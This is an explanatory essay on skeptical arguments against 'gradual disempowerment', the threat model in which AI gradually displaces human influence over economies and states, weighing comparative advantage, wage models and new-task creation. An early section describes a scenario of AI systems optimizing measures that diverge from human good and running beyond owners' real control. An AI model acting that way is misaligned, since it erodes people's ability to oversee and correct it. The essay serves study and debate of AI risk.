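# Skeptical arguments that gradual disempowerment is unlikely or manageable

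## What does the gradual disempowerment argument claim, and which steps do skeptics deny?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over economies, states and culture, without a sudden AI takeover. The term comes from Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who released their argument in January 2025. They published a version later that year in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

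Earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly concerned people misusing AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or misaligned AI (AI that behaves in ways its developers or users don't intend) abruptly seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI system plotting to take it. Companies, ministries and broadcasters hand over one role after another to AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, and eventually people can no longer steer the institutions they live under.

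In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument and thinks it is understated. He expects the "gradual" process to take years rather than generations, and cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that suggests five to ten years.

Those who think this a serious risk are the proponents in what follows, and those who think it unlikely or manageable are the skeptics.

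### The six premises

Kulveit and colleagues build their paper around six core claims. Regrouped by the points at which a critic can object, the argument runs like this:

1. **AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in most social roles.** These include paid work, but also decision-making, art and even companionship.
2. **Institutions have served people largely because they needed them.** Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
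3. **Competition pushes decision-makers to replace people.** Those who refuse lose ground to those who don't.
4. **Losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.** A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
5. **Formal controls such as votes and ownership do not compensate.** People keep their rights on paper, and the rights move less and less.
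6. **The loss becomes irreversible.** Past some point, people no longer have the means to take their influence back.

Premise 2 is the least familiar of these. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons institutions serve people. One is that people influence them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need people in order to function, so they tend to serve them even apart from votes or laws. One can call this tendency implicit alignment. The need gives people leverage, because an institution would suffer if they withheld their work, taxes, service or consent. This leverage is easy to overlook, since nobody has yet lived in a society without it.

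### A state that taxes wages and a state that taxes AI

Taxes illustrate the idea. In OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7%, and corporate income tax 11.9%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). The US federal government relies much more on taxing people's incomes. Individual income taxes made up 52.9% of its receipts for the fiscal year through June, and social insurance and retirement taxes made up 33.3%, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026).

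If a mass work stoppage wiped out a tenth of the income behind those two American taxes for a year, and revenue fell in proportion, the federal government would lose about 8.6% of its receipts. That is about $480 billion on the Congressional Budget Office's projection for fiscal 2026, a loss no government could ignore. A government that relies on such taxes also has a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax.

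If a state raised 90% of its money from the profits of AI companies and 10% from people's earnings, the same stoppage would cost it 1% of its revenue. If the treasury wanted more revenue, a power station for a data center may well be a better investment than a school. The citizens may have the same constitution and right to vote as before, but they would have lost a way to penalize the government for ignoring them, and the companies that run the data centers would have gained one.

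(The figures are only a rough measure of how far states depend on work. Some personal income tax falls on capital and pensions, as the OECD notes in a separate chapter of the same volume. In the other direction, a good part of what governments collect in consumption taxes comes out of wages that people have spent.)

Something like the second state already exists. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI use, compares it with rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of their citizens' labor, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. The paper also claims that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, both high-income countries. Correcting this makes the comparison more useful, because Saudi Arabia shows that a population can be fairly comfortable and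 still have very little say in how it is governed.

Mowshowitz, though a proponent, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, alluding to Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel, or not show up for work, but concedes that dictators have also needed workers and soldiers and have often treated them terribly. So premise 2 can't mean that needing people makes a government good. At most, that need limits how badly a government treats people, and proponents fear what will happen when the limit is gone.

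### How the process would run

In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours illustrates premise 3, the pressure to replace people, with a scenario. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, and a politician takes on AI advisers and wins elections. Both feel successful, not disempowered, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. People only then begin to see signs that the systems are optimizing for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for humans.

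At each step, the person who hands a task or decision to an AI system is acting sensibly, so proponents don't expect ordinary prudence to stop the process.

Premise 4 is that people cannot rely on their strength in one domain to make up for a loss in another, for example by voting for the state to protect their incomes if wages collapse. Without this premise, the argument would describe separate problems in separate domains. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, while AI gives governments new influence over what citizens think and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organize.

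In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out feedback that slows the process, such as protest, political mobilization and open conflict, and so depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI may itself set off upheavals, which could send events in several directions.

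Premise 5 concerns what remains once people have lost their leverage. Proponents think that voters and shareholders could end up in a position like that of the British King, in whose name customs officers collect duties that he does not set. Mowshowitz argues that this part of the case needs a premise the paper leaves unstated, namely that AI systems will increasingly run without any owner's real control, because an owner who insists on approving every move will lose to one who sets a goal and steps back.

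The argument also doesn't need some assumptions that readers tend to attribute to it. On Mowshowitz's list, the AIs need not be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude. The economist Tyler Cowen focuses on collusion in a well-known reply on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He calls the paper one of the smarter arguments on the subject, but sees no reason to think that a critical mass of AIs would collude against people, least of all across the US-China border. He may well be right, but his objection doesn't refute any of the argument's six premises.

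Two of Cowen's other points do address the argument. Cowen thinks cheap copies of leading AI models suggest a decentralized future with "plenty of human ownership," which directly challenges premise 5. Cowen also asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Mowshowitz replies that no single body ever was, but that human preferences, though unequally weighted, still shaped events more than anything else did. The argument depends only on this looser kind of influence. Still, Cowen's question is a fair warning against comparing the AI future to an imagined past in which ordinary people ran things.

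### Comfort, influence, and whose influence

Both sides often conflate three questions: whether people will stay comfortable, whether they will keep their influence, and whether everyone would lose that influence or only most people would.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catalog of ways in which AI could end or cripple civilization, allows that people might stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful say over where civilization goes. It rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). A low score describes only one moment. The loss counts as permanent only if people also have no realistic means of restoring their influence, which requires separate evidence. Rising incomes are therefore weak evidence about premise 5, and showing that people have lost influence is not enough to establish premise 6.

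Proponents think that loss of influence and extinction are linked in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes a lot of resources, and that people who can no longer command resources might eventually fail to secure even food and shelter, which at the extreme would mean extinction. A skeptic can accept that people would lose influence but reject this further step, arguing that a rich enough society would feed everyone anyway.

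The scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also does not specify how influence is distributed, so the same score could describe quite different societies. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, describes one such society in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Voters elect whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, and are content because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy, decide where investment goes and shape what people read. Most people have lost their influence in this scenario, which is an example of power concentration, in which a small group holds most economic and political control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument end in either power concentration or misaligned AI.

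### Which argument denies which premise

Some skeptics think gradual disempowerment is unlikely because a premise of the argument is false. They may expect human work to keep its value, for instance, so that the process never starts. Others accept that it may start but think people can stop it. A long fall in the labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work, would be strong evidence against the view that wages will hold up, but little evidence against the view that governments will tax AI once wages fall. People who hold the second view must still explain who will act, and with what leverage, when people have already lost some of it.

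80,000 Hours mentions another position, that people might lose control and the result might still be good, for example if benevolent AI ran society well. This is a disagreement about values more than about what will happen.

The skeptics come from several fields, and their field partly predicts which part of the argument they attack. Economists tend to attack premises 1 and 5, appealing to ownership and to comparative advantage, which belongs to the producer who gives up least by doing a task, even if another producer does it better. Some computer scientists, who regard AI as a "normal technology," doubt the speed that premise 3 seems to require. Writers who draw on sociology, like Jedlička, ask why the argument expects so little resistance. AI safety researchers are on both sides. Both the paper, led by a group called Alignment of Complex Systems, and Davidson's critique came from that community.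 CBS News brought the dispute to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

| Skeptical argument | Premise it denies | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage keeps human work valuable | 1 | Unlikely |
| New tasks replace the ones AI takes over | 1 | Unlikely |
| Customers will pay for work because a person does it | 1 | Unlikely |
| People own the capital, including the AI | 5 | Unlikely |
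| The law keeps a responsible human behind every AI system | 3 and 5 | Manageable |
| AI spreads slowly, and hospitals, courts, governments and armies hold back | 3 | Both |
| Institutions adapted to earlier technologies | 6, and tacitly 2 | Manageable |
| Voters and organized workers will resist | 4 and 5 | Manageable |
| Gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes | 6 | Manageable |
| A few people gain power, so not everyone loses it | None; it disputes who loses | Neither |

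The argument depends on all six premises, so a skeptic has to refute only one. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). Even with those odds, that figure is probably too low, because some premises make others more likely. AI that can replace people in most roles also increases the competition to use it, and people who have lost their jobs and savings will find it harder to reverse the changes.

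Some of the skeptical arguments also share a premise. The first three in the table all rely on human work keeping its market value, so a general collapse in wages would weaken all three. The arguments from ownership, law and democratic resistance would survive, but skeptics would then have to rely much more on each of them.

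## Does comparative advantage keep human work valuable?

Many economists doubt that human work would lose its value even if AI became better than people at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by doing it, so even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. If this carries over to people and AI, the first premise of the gradual disempowerment argument, that AI will replace people in most roles, looks much weaker.

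### Carrots and bananas

In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), the economist Josh Hendrickson illustrates the principle with two farmers. If each spends all their time on one crop, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at growing both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. The carrots given up are the opportunity cost of a banana. Betty's is lower, so she should grow bananas and Adam should grow carrots.

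Now suppose a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive, so that he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He is now far better than Betty at growing both, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, so Betty should still grow the bananas. Say they trade at 3 carrots per banana. Betty gets 15 carrots for her 5 bananas, when she could have grown only 10. Adam gives her 15 carrots, when growing the bananas himself would have meant growing 20 fewer carrots. Both gain from the trade, and Betty still has work.

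### The doctor and the price of compute

The blogger Noah Smith applied comparative advantage to AI in his essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). In his example, an AI system using one unit of compute (the computing capacity needed to run or train AI) produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit of compute would produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so using it in the clinic gives up $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, society gets $2,200.

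Hendrickson gives the general condition. People do a task whenever

wage ÷ human productivity < price of compute ÷ AI productivity

where both productivities are for that particular task. The left side is what a given amount of work costs if a person does it, and the right side is what it costs if an AI does it.

The condition also puts a ceiling on wages. Smith's doctor does a fifth of the AI's work in an hour, so nobody will pay her more than a fifth of the price of a unit of compute. At $2,000 per unit the ceiling is $400, which doesn't affect her because her work is worth only $200. At $50 per unit the ceiling is $10, so she keeps her comparative advantage and her job but earns $10 an hour.

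Much therefore depends on what compute will cost, and that depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than the supply of compute. Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become very cheap. Smith replies that no amount of abundance would matter, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more of what AI does best, and so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising. But a richer society also has more compute to meet that demand. Smith's example has one unit of compute and two jobs for it. With a million units, the $2,000 engineering jobs may run out, and some of the compute would then go to work worth $900, or $50.

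The doctor's one-fifth may also shrink. In a preliminary study of the US economy, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that the productivity of machines and other capital on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. If AI's productivity grew faster than doctors' by just that margin, her one-fifth would fall to one-tenth in about 23 years. The price of compute would then have to double to keep her ceiling unchanged.

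Hendrickson accepts that wages will fall relative to the price of compute, and his argument relies on it. As AI improves, employers want more compute and less labor, so labor becomes relatively cheaper until it is worth hiring people again. He also expects people to invent new labor-intensive tasks, which is a separate argument. Wages can fall relative to the price of compute without losing purchasing power. But comparative advantage gives a reason to expect jobs, not any particular level of pay, and Hendrickson concedes that it is little comfort if people earn only enough to survive.

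### Horses, land and energy

Smith narrows the claim in a 2026 repost of the essay, where he complains that most readers took him to be promising good jobs however capable AI becomes. He had said only that such jobs are possible, and that one reason to expect them would be a limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on data centers' use of land and energy. He now favors some restriction of that kind, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

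The example of horses shows why the limit on AI must not also apply to people. After motor vehicles arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed anyway. Feed had become cheaper, but according to Smith, the city land under the stables and the time people spent looking after the animals had become too valuable. Horses could still do useful work, but it was worth less than the cost of keeping them.

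People could end up in the same position if the owners of AI outbid them for energy, which goes into food, heating and nearly everything else they buy. Smith points to milder precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, and households nearby sometimes run short. Historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

He doubts that AI will do this to everyone, for two reasons. The first is that energy isn't what makes compute expensive. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so the scarce inputs must be mostly things people don't need to live. This seems right about chipmaking today, but it is less convincing about a future in which AI can do every job, because AI could then build the chip factories too.

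Smith's other reason is that governments would step in before people starved. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to the original essay, objects that this is no longer economics. This hope about politics may be reasonable, but relying on it is awkward for skeptics of gradual disempowerment. They appeal to comparative advantage to show that people will keep earning, and so keep some leverage over their governments. If people keep earning only because governments protect them, the skeptics have assumed what they set out to show.

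According to the reply, the textbook story also overlooks that most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time. If AI surgeons save more patients, a hospital has good reason not to give a human surgeon the operating room, however low the wage. To adapt Smith's example, suppose that each appointment ties up rooms and equipment that an AI could use to produce $300 of value elsewhere. The doctor's $200 of work then loses $100 even if she works for nothing. This problem doesn't arise for Adam and Betty because their example leaves out the field. Human work also has overheads, since explaining a job to a person may take longer than an AI would need to do it.

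### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

In an essay for the research organization Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett makes the fullest case against relying on comparative advantage. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks. He argues that specializing and trading leaves both sides better off than not trading, but doesn't guarantee that a person can live on the income.

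He starts from a standard production function:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ

Y is GDP, A is the level of technology, L is labor, and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows. AI that can fully replace a worker adds to L.

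Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the labor supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't fall. Barnett calls the simple version of his argument imprecise because AI would help build factories and improve technology.

The argument is hard to escape because production needs land, or something else that investment can't increase. Barnett adds land as a third factor and holds it fixed. If the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in both labor and capital lowers wages by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves them. Better technology can offset this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it could keep doing so for many years after AGI arrives. But it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by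 about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages also tended to fall toward subsistence, but subsistence acted as a floor. If wages fell below it, workers died, labor became scarce and wages recovered. AI replaces that floor with the cost of running an AI that does the same work, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

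Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are his guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and customers who prefer them. The point about physical limits doesn't support the 2045 figure, since nobody expects technology to reach those limits within 20 years. That figure depends on whether AI systems multiply much faster than railroads, factories and power plants. Barnett stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, and he is broadly optimistic that people will live well on dividends, government benefits or charity.

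### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about how much workers will matter. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he examines what happens in the long run, assuming that some finite amount of compute can reproduce any kind of human work, which is how he defines AGI, and that total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Growth stalls without bottleneck work. As the economy grows, either the amount of this work keeps increasing or its price rises steeply. He suggests energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. People value supplementary work, such as hospitality, design, crafts and, he suspects, academic economics, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

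In the model, compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialize completely. Suppose AI produced only energy and people handled all the deliveries. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so before long there would be plenty of energy and too few people to make deliveries. The best use for the next unit of compute would then be deliveries. AI is like a huge country trading with a tiny one, humanity, in that the huge country can make both goods and set their relative prices.

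From then on, compute and people are interchangeable at fixed rates. If it takes 5 units of compute to do an accountant's work, then hiring an accountant is just like finding 5 more units of compute, because that is how much she frees for other uses. Leaving aside the supplementary work that machines never take over, output becomes

Y = p × (Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and p is the output from one unit. Restrepo assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, so output is simply proportional to the size of the pool. Before AGI, labor and capital multiply each other, and machines without workers produce nothing. Now they add.

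The accountant therefore earns 5 × p, the value of the compute she saves. Her wage stays above zero because compute is scarce and has other uses. The ceiling on the wage of Smith's doctor also applies to people who do supplementary work that hasn't been automated. They earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, or else someone would replace them.

The labor share can't exceed H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the computing power of all human brains and Q is that of all computers. This limit goes to zero as Q grows, though that could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and that one human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these very rough figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as all computers combined. If the stock of compute doubled every year, it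 would match the brains in 16 to 23 years. Ten doublings later, the labor share could be at most about 0.1%.

Average wages nevertheless end up at least as high as they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work as before and produce output worth what they used to earn. A competitive economy already maximizes total output, so the move can't increase it. The workers must therefore have been contributing at least that much outside the zone, and being paid at least that much.

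The proof is about workers as a group, so some may lose badly. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production needs land, people in the zone have to compete with AI for it, and the proof no longer holds. Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly on this point. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and land rents together would still rise, and people own the land. Tenants may not benefit, however, because the gain could go to landowners.

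Restrepo's model gives Smith some support in the version where AI does scientific research. In the basic version, the price of compute settles at a constant level and wages settle with it. When AI does research, technology keeps improving and each unit of compute produces more and more. Restrepo's equations imply that the price of compute and the wages of production workers then rise indefinitely, as Smith says they should. But output rises even faster, so the labor share still goes to zero.

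The transition also depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If know-how is scarce, people with a given skill may earn a large premium for the last task that AI can't do, then lose it as soon as AI learns to do it. Smith describes a similar pattern in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages hold up until machines take over the last task and then suddenly drop. Both optimists and pessimists should therefore expect work that AI can't yet do to be highly paid for now.

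### How much of this survives criticism?

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response published with Restrepo's chapter, offers support to both sides. It shows that his results don't require AI that can do everything, only AI that can do a set of tasks that lets output grow without limit. So the existence of a few jobs that only people can do, such as professional sports, doesn't refute the model.

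They are less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could be better off now than in either of those cases. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also hold back growth, which is a version of Barnett's point. And if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, workers might not receive what they contribute, because the model's guarantee of that pay depends on competitive markets, which somebody has to maintain in practice.

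Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines in many computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year.

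*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, shares two authors with the previous paper but suggests that this kind of delay is less dependable. It treats training a system as a fixed cost, which gives AI its greatest advantage in tasks that a company performs on a large scale. It projects that by 2035 computer-vision automation will reach only 23% of US firms, but that these firms will account for 60% of employment. In its model, the labor share falls at first and later recovers, as AI becomes a poorer substitute for the work that remains.

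The best hope for the labor share may be work that AI can never do at any price. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one of Restrepo's assumptions, so that no amount of compute can replace people in some essential physical task. The labor share then settles at a positive level, which is 50% in an economy where physical and cognitive work matter equally. But "never" has to be literally true. If physical work is merely ten million times as expensive to automate as cognitive work, the labor share in Bara's example stays near 50% for about 80 years and then goes to zero. (The dates themselves mean little, since the example has a workforce of about half a million people.)

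Teamwork can also keep human work valuable. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers who score the reverse. A firm's competence depends more on its weaker skill, so a coder or writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8, while an equal mix of the two reaches 5. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any one of these workers but less competent than the team. This may help explain why AI systems that match people on many tests have not yet transformed the economy.

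It also suggests how the protection could fail. Human skill commands a premium because its supply is fixed, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the compute. In Imas and colleagues' model, very large AI firms can suddenly outcompete human ones once AI systems coordinate well enough for their firms to become more efficient as they grow.

### What a strike would cost

Even if the optimists are right about pay, and people in 2060 earn twice what they earn now, it still matters what would happen if they all stopped working.

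If all workers went on strike in the economy that Barnett starts from, where labor and capital multiply each other, output would fall to zero and the owners of capital would earn nothing. In Restrepo's economy, output would fall only by the value of the strikers' work, which equals the wages they would lose. Once the disruption was over, the owners of compute would be no worse off. Tax revenue would also fall little if it already came mainly from AI companies' profits. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, while in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

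A strike by supplementary workers would be a little more effective, because customers would notice if every hotel and concert hall closed. But the economy would keep growing without their work, and employers could buy compute to replace them at a price somewhat above the old wage, which limits how much the strikers could demand. Supplementary workers could therefore earn good wages and still have little power when they strike.

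(Some work matters politically out of all proportion to its effect on GDP. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, yet a judge who refuses to approve an order can stop a government. Policing and national security are on his list of bottlenecks, which means that in his model machines end up doing them.)

Workers can lose leverage long before AI does everything. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model what happens when technology simplifies a job, as it has in fast food and warehouses. Each worker produces more, but wages can still fall. Since almost anyone can now do the job, the employer can easily fill a vacancy and the worker has less to bargain with.

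People without economic leverage could still revolt. In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) build a model in which automation widens inequality and so makes revolt more likely. A state run for the owners of capital can respond by limiting automation, sharing the gains or repressing the workers. It usually chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, and repression allows more automation. The state in the model serves only capital owners, so the result doesn't apply directly to a democracy. But in the same model, growing automation also leads capital owners to support a coup against a democracy.

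The most direct challenge to Restrepo's ending is that he has overlooked a bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheaper to do, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to check that work and take responsibility for it. If they are right, a strike by these checkers could halt much of the economy. But they also think the role is unstable. Junior staff no longer get the routine work through which they would have become experts, and senior staff turn their own knowledge into training data for their replacements. Each company also has an incentive to skip the checks and let others bear the risk, so a strike gives checkers leverage only if their employer can't ship the product without their approval.

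## Will new tasks replace the ones AI takes over?

Comparative advantage concerns how people and AI would divide a given list of tasks, but many skeptics also expect the list to grow. Machines took over most farm work, and the farmhands' descendants became nurses, programmers and conference planners. If AI leads to enough new work at which people outperform it, the first premise of the gradual disempowerment argument fails, even if most of today's jobs disappear.

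### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of this process. Suppose an insurer's clerks do ten tasks, and software takes over four of them. The insurer now needs fewer clerks for each policy it sells, which is the displacement effect. Policies also become cheaper, so customers buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, which increases the demand for workers. This is the productivity effect. Finally, new tasks may appear, such as investigating fraud in online claims. If people have an advantage over software in these tasks, the tasks create more work for people, which is the reinstatement effect.

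The productivity effect can be small. If the software is only slightly cheaper than the clerks, its owners collect what used to be wages for four tasks, while prices barely fall. Even a large productivity effect may not restore the labor share, because the owners' income grows too. New tasks are more dependable because, in this theory, they always raise both the demand for labor and labor's share of income.

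The historical estimates are less reassuring than the theory. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarizes estimates that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017, before today's AI chatbots existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in recent decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, as well as slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

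### Jobs that had no name in 1940

The best-known evidence for the optimistic view is in *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the census had added since 1940.

Autor and colleagues looked for new job titles by comparing successive editions of an index that helps Census Bureau staff classify the job descriptions people write on their forms. They discarded titles that merely reworded old ones. When staff repeatedly come across a title that doesn't fit the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010.

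The index doesn't record how many people hold each title, so they had to estimate it. If 60 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new and a million people work in it, they count 600,000 people as doing new work. They checked this method against the original job descriptions from the 1940 census. Occupations with more new titles had more people in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the 60% estimate may be too high.

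A new job title also doesn't always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" was added in 2010, but people were serving wine long before then. Many of the additions are specialties that grew large enough to need a name.

For AI, the study's findings about where new work comes from matter more than the 60% figure. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, meaning that it could improve or extend what those workers offered. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry workers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians.

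New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation and where demand was growing for other reasons, such as changes in the age of the population. Automation didn't produce new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To test whether inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues looked at shifts in patenting that resulted from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and found the same pattern. They also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly since 1980, while augmentation's positive effect on demand has not grown.

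Augmentation therefore created many of the new jobs that are wrongly credited to automation, and historically the two have tended to arrive together in the same occupations. AI both automates and augments work, and the mix may be shifting. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude through its website looks like automation, meaning that the user hands over the task and the model carries it out. When companies connect their own software to Claude, the share is about three quarters.

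### How long do people keep a new task?

New tasks protect people's jobs only if people are better at them than machines when the tasks appear and for a good while afterwards. In the past this happened almost automatically, because each machine did only the job it was built for, so people kept a new task until engineers designed a machine for it.

A general-purpose AI system may be able to take on a new task as soon as someone describes it. How long people keep each new task before AI learns it then matters as much as how many new tasks appear. Suppose 100 new tasks appear every year and machines need 40 years to learn each one. After the first 40 years, there are always 4,000 tasks that only people can do. If AI needs only 2 years, there are 200, and 20 times as many tasks would have to appear each year to make up the difference.

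There is reason to expect people to have some head start over AI on new tasks. Catalini and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, argue that AI can take over whatever people can measure. A task that nobody has done before is hard to measure because it has no records or agreed standard of success. But doing the task creates records, and the researchers expect AI to turn more and more of the world into data, so the head start could keep getting shorter.

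New tasks also have to be the kind that preserves people's leverage. "Hypnotherapist" and "drama therapist" are among the job titles added since the 1970s, but they are supplementary work in Restrepo's sense, which gives people little leverage even if it pays well.

### Directing, checking and answering for AI

The most promising source of important new work is AI, because somebody has to tell AI systems what to do, check their work and answer for the results. Catalini and colleagues expect people to move into these roles as directors, verifiers and underwriters. An underwriter accepts the loss if the AI's work is bad, much as an insurer would.

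They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result is harder to reduce because checking takes human time and experience. They think this explains why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. An expert may need weeks to decide whether a long engineering report is sound, even if AI wrote it in an hour. If AI produces a thousand such reports, checking them carefully will take a lot of experts.

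But AI can do some of the checking too. Automated tests catch many software bugs, and proof-checking programs verify mathematics line by line. If AI can take over whatever people can measure, as Catalini and colleagues argue, checking work against a clear standard should be among the easier tasks to automate. People would still handle cases where the standard is unclear, such as judging whether a plan is what the client really wanted.

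Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes. A checker who misses one mistake in ten, regardless of what the AI finds hard, lets about 10 through. A second AI system that cannot see 80 of the same mistakes lets at least 80 through. This is a good argument against having a model check its own work, but it is weaker against a checker that has different training or runs experiments instead of just reading the answer.

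The argument is also more about safety than about jobs. A company that trusts an automated check will dismiss its human checkers whether or not that trust is justified. The law could require a person to sign off anyway, but then the job would depend on the law rather than on people being better at checking.

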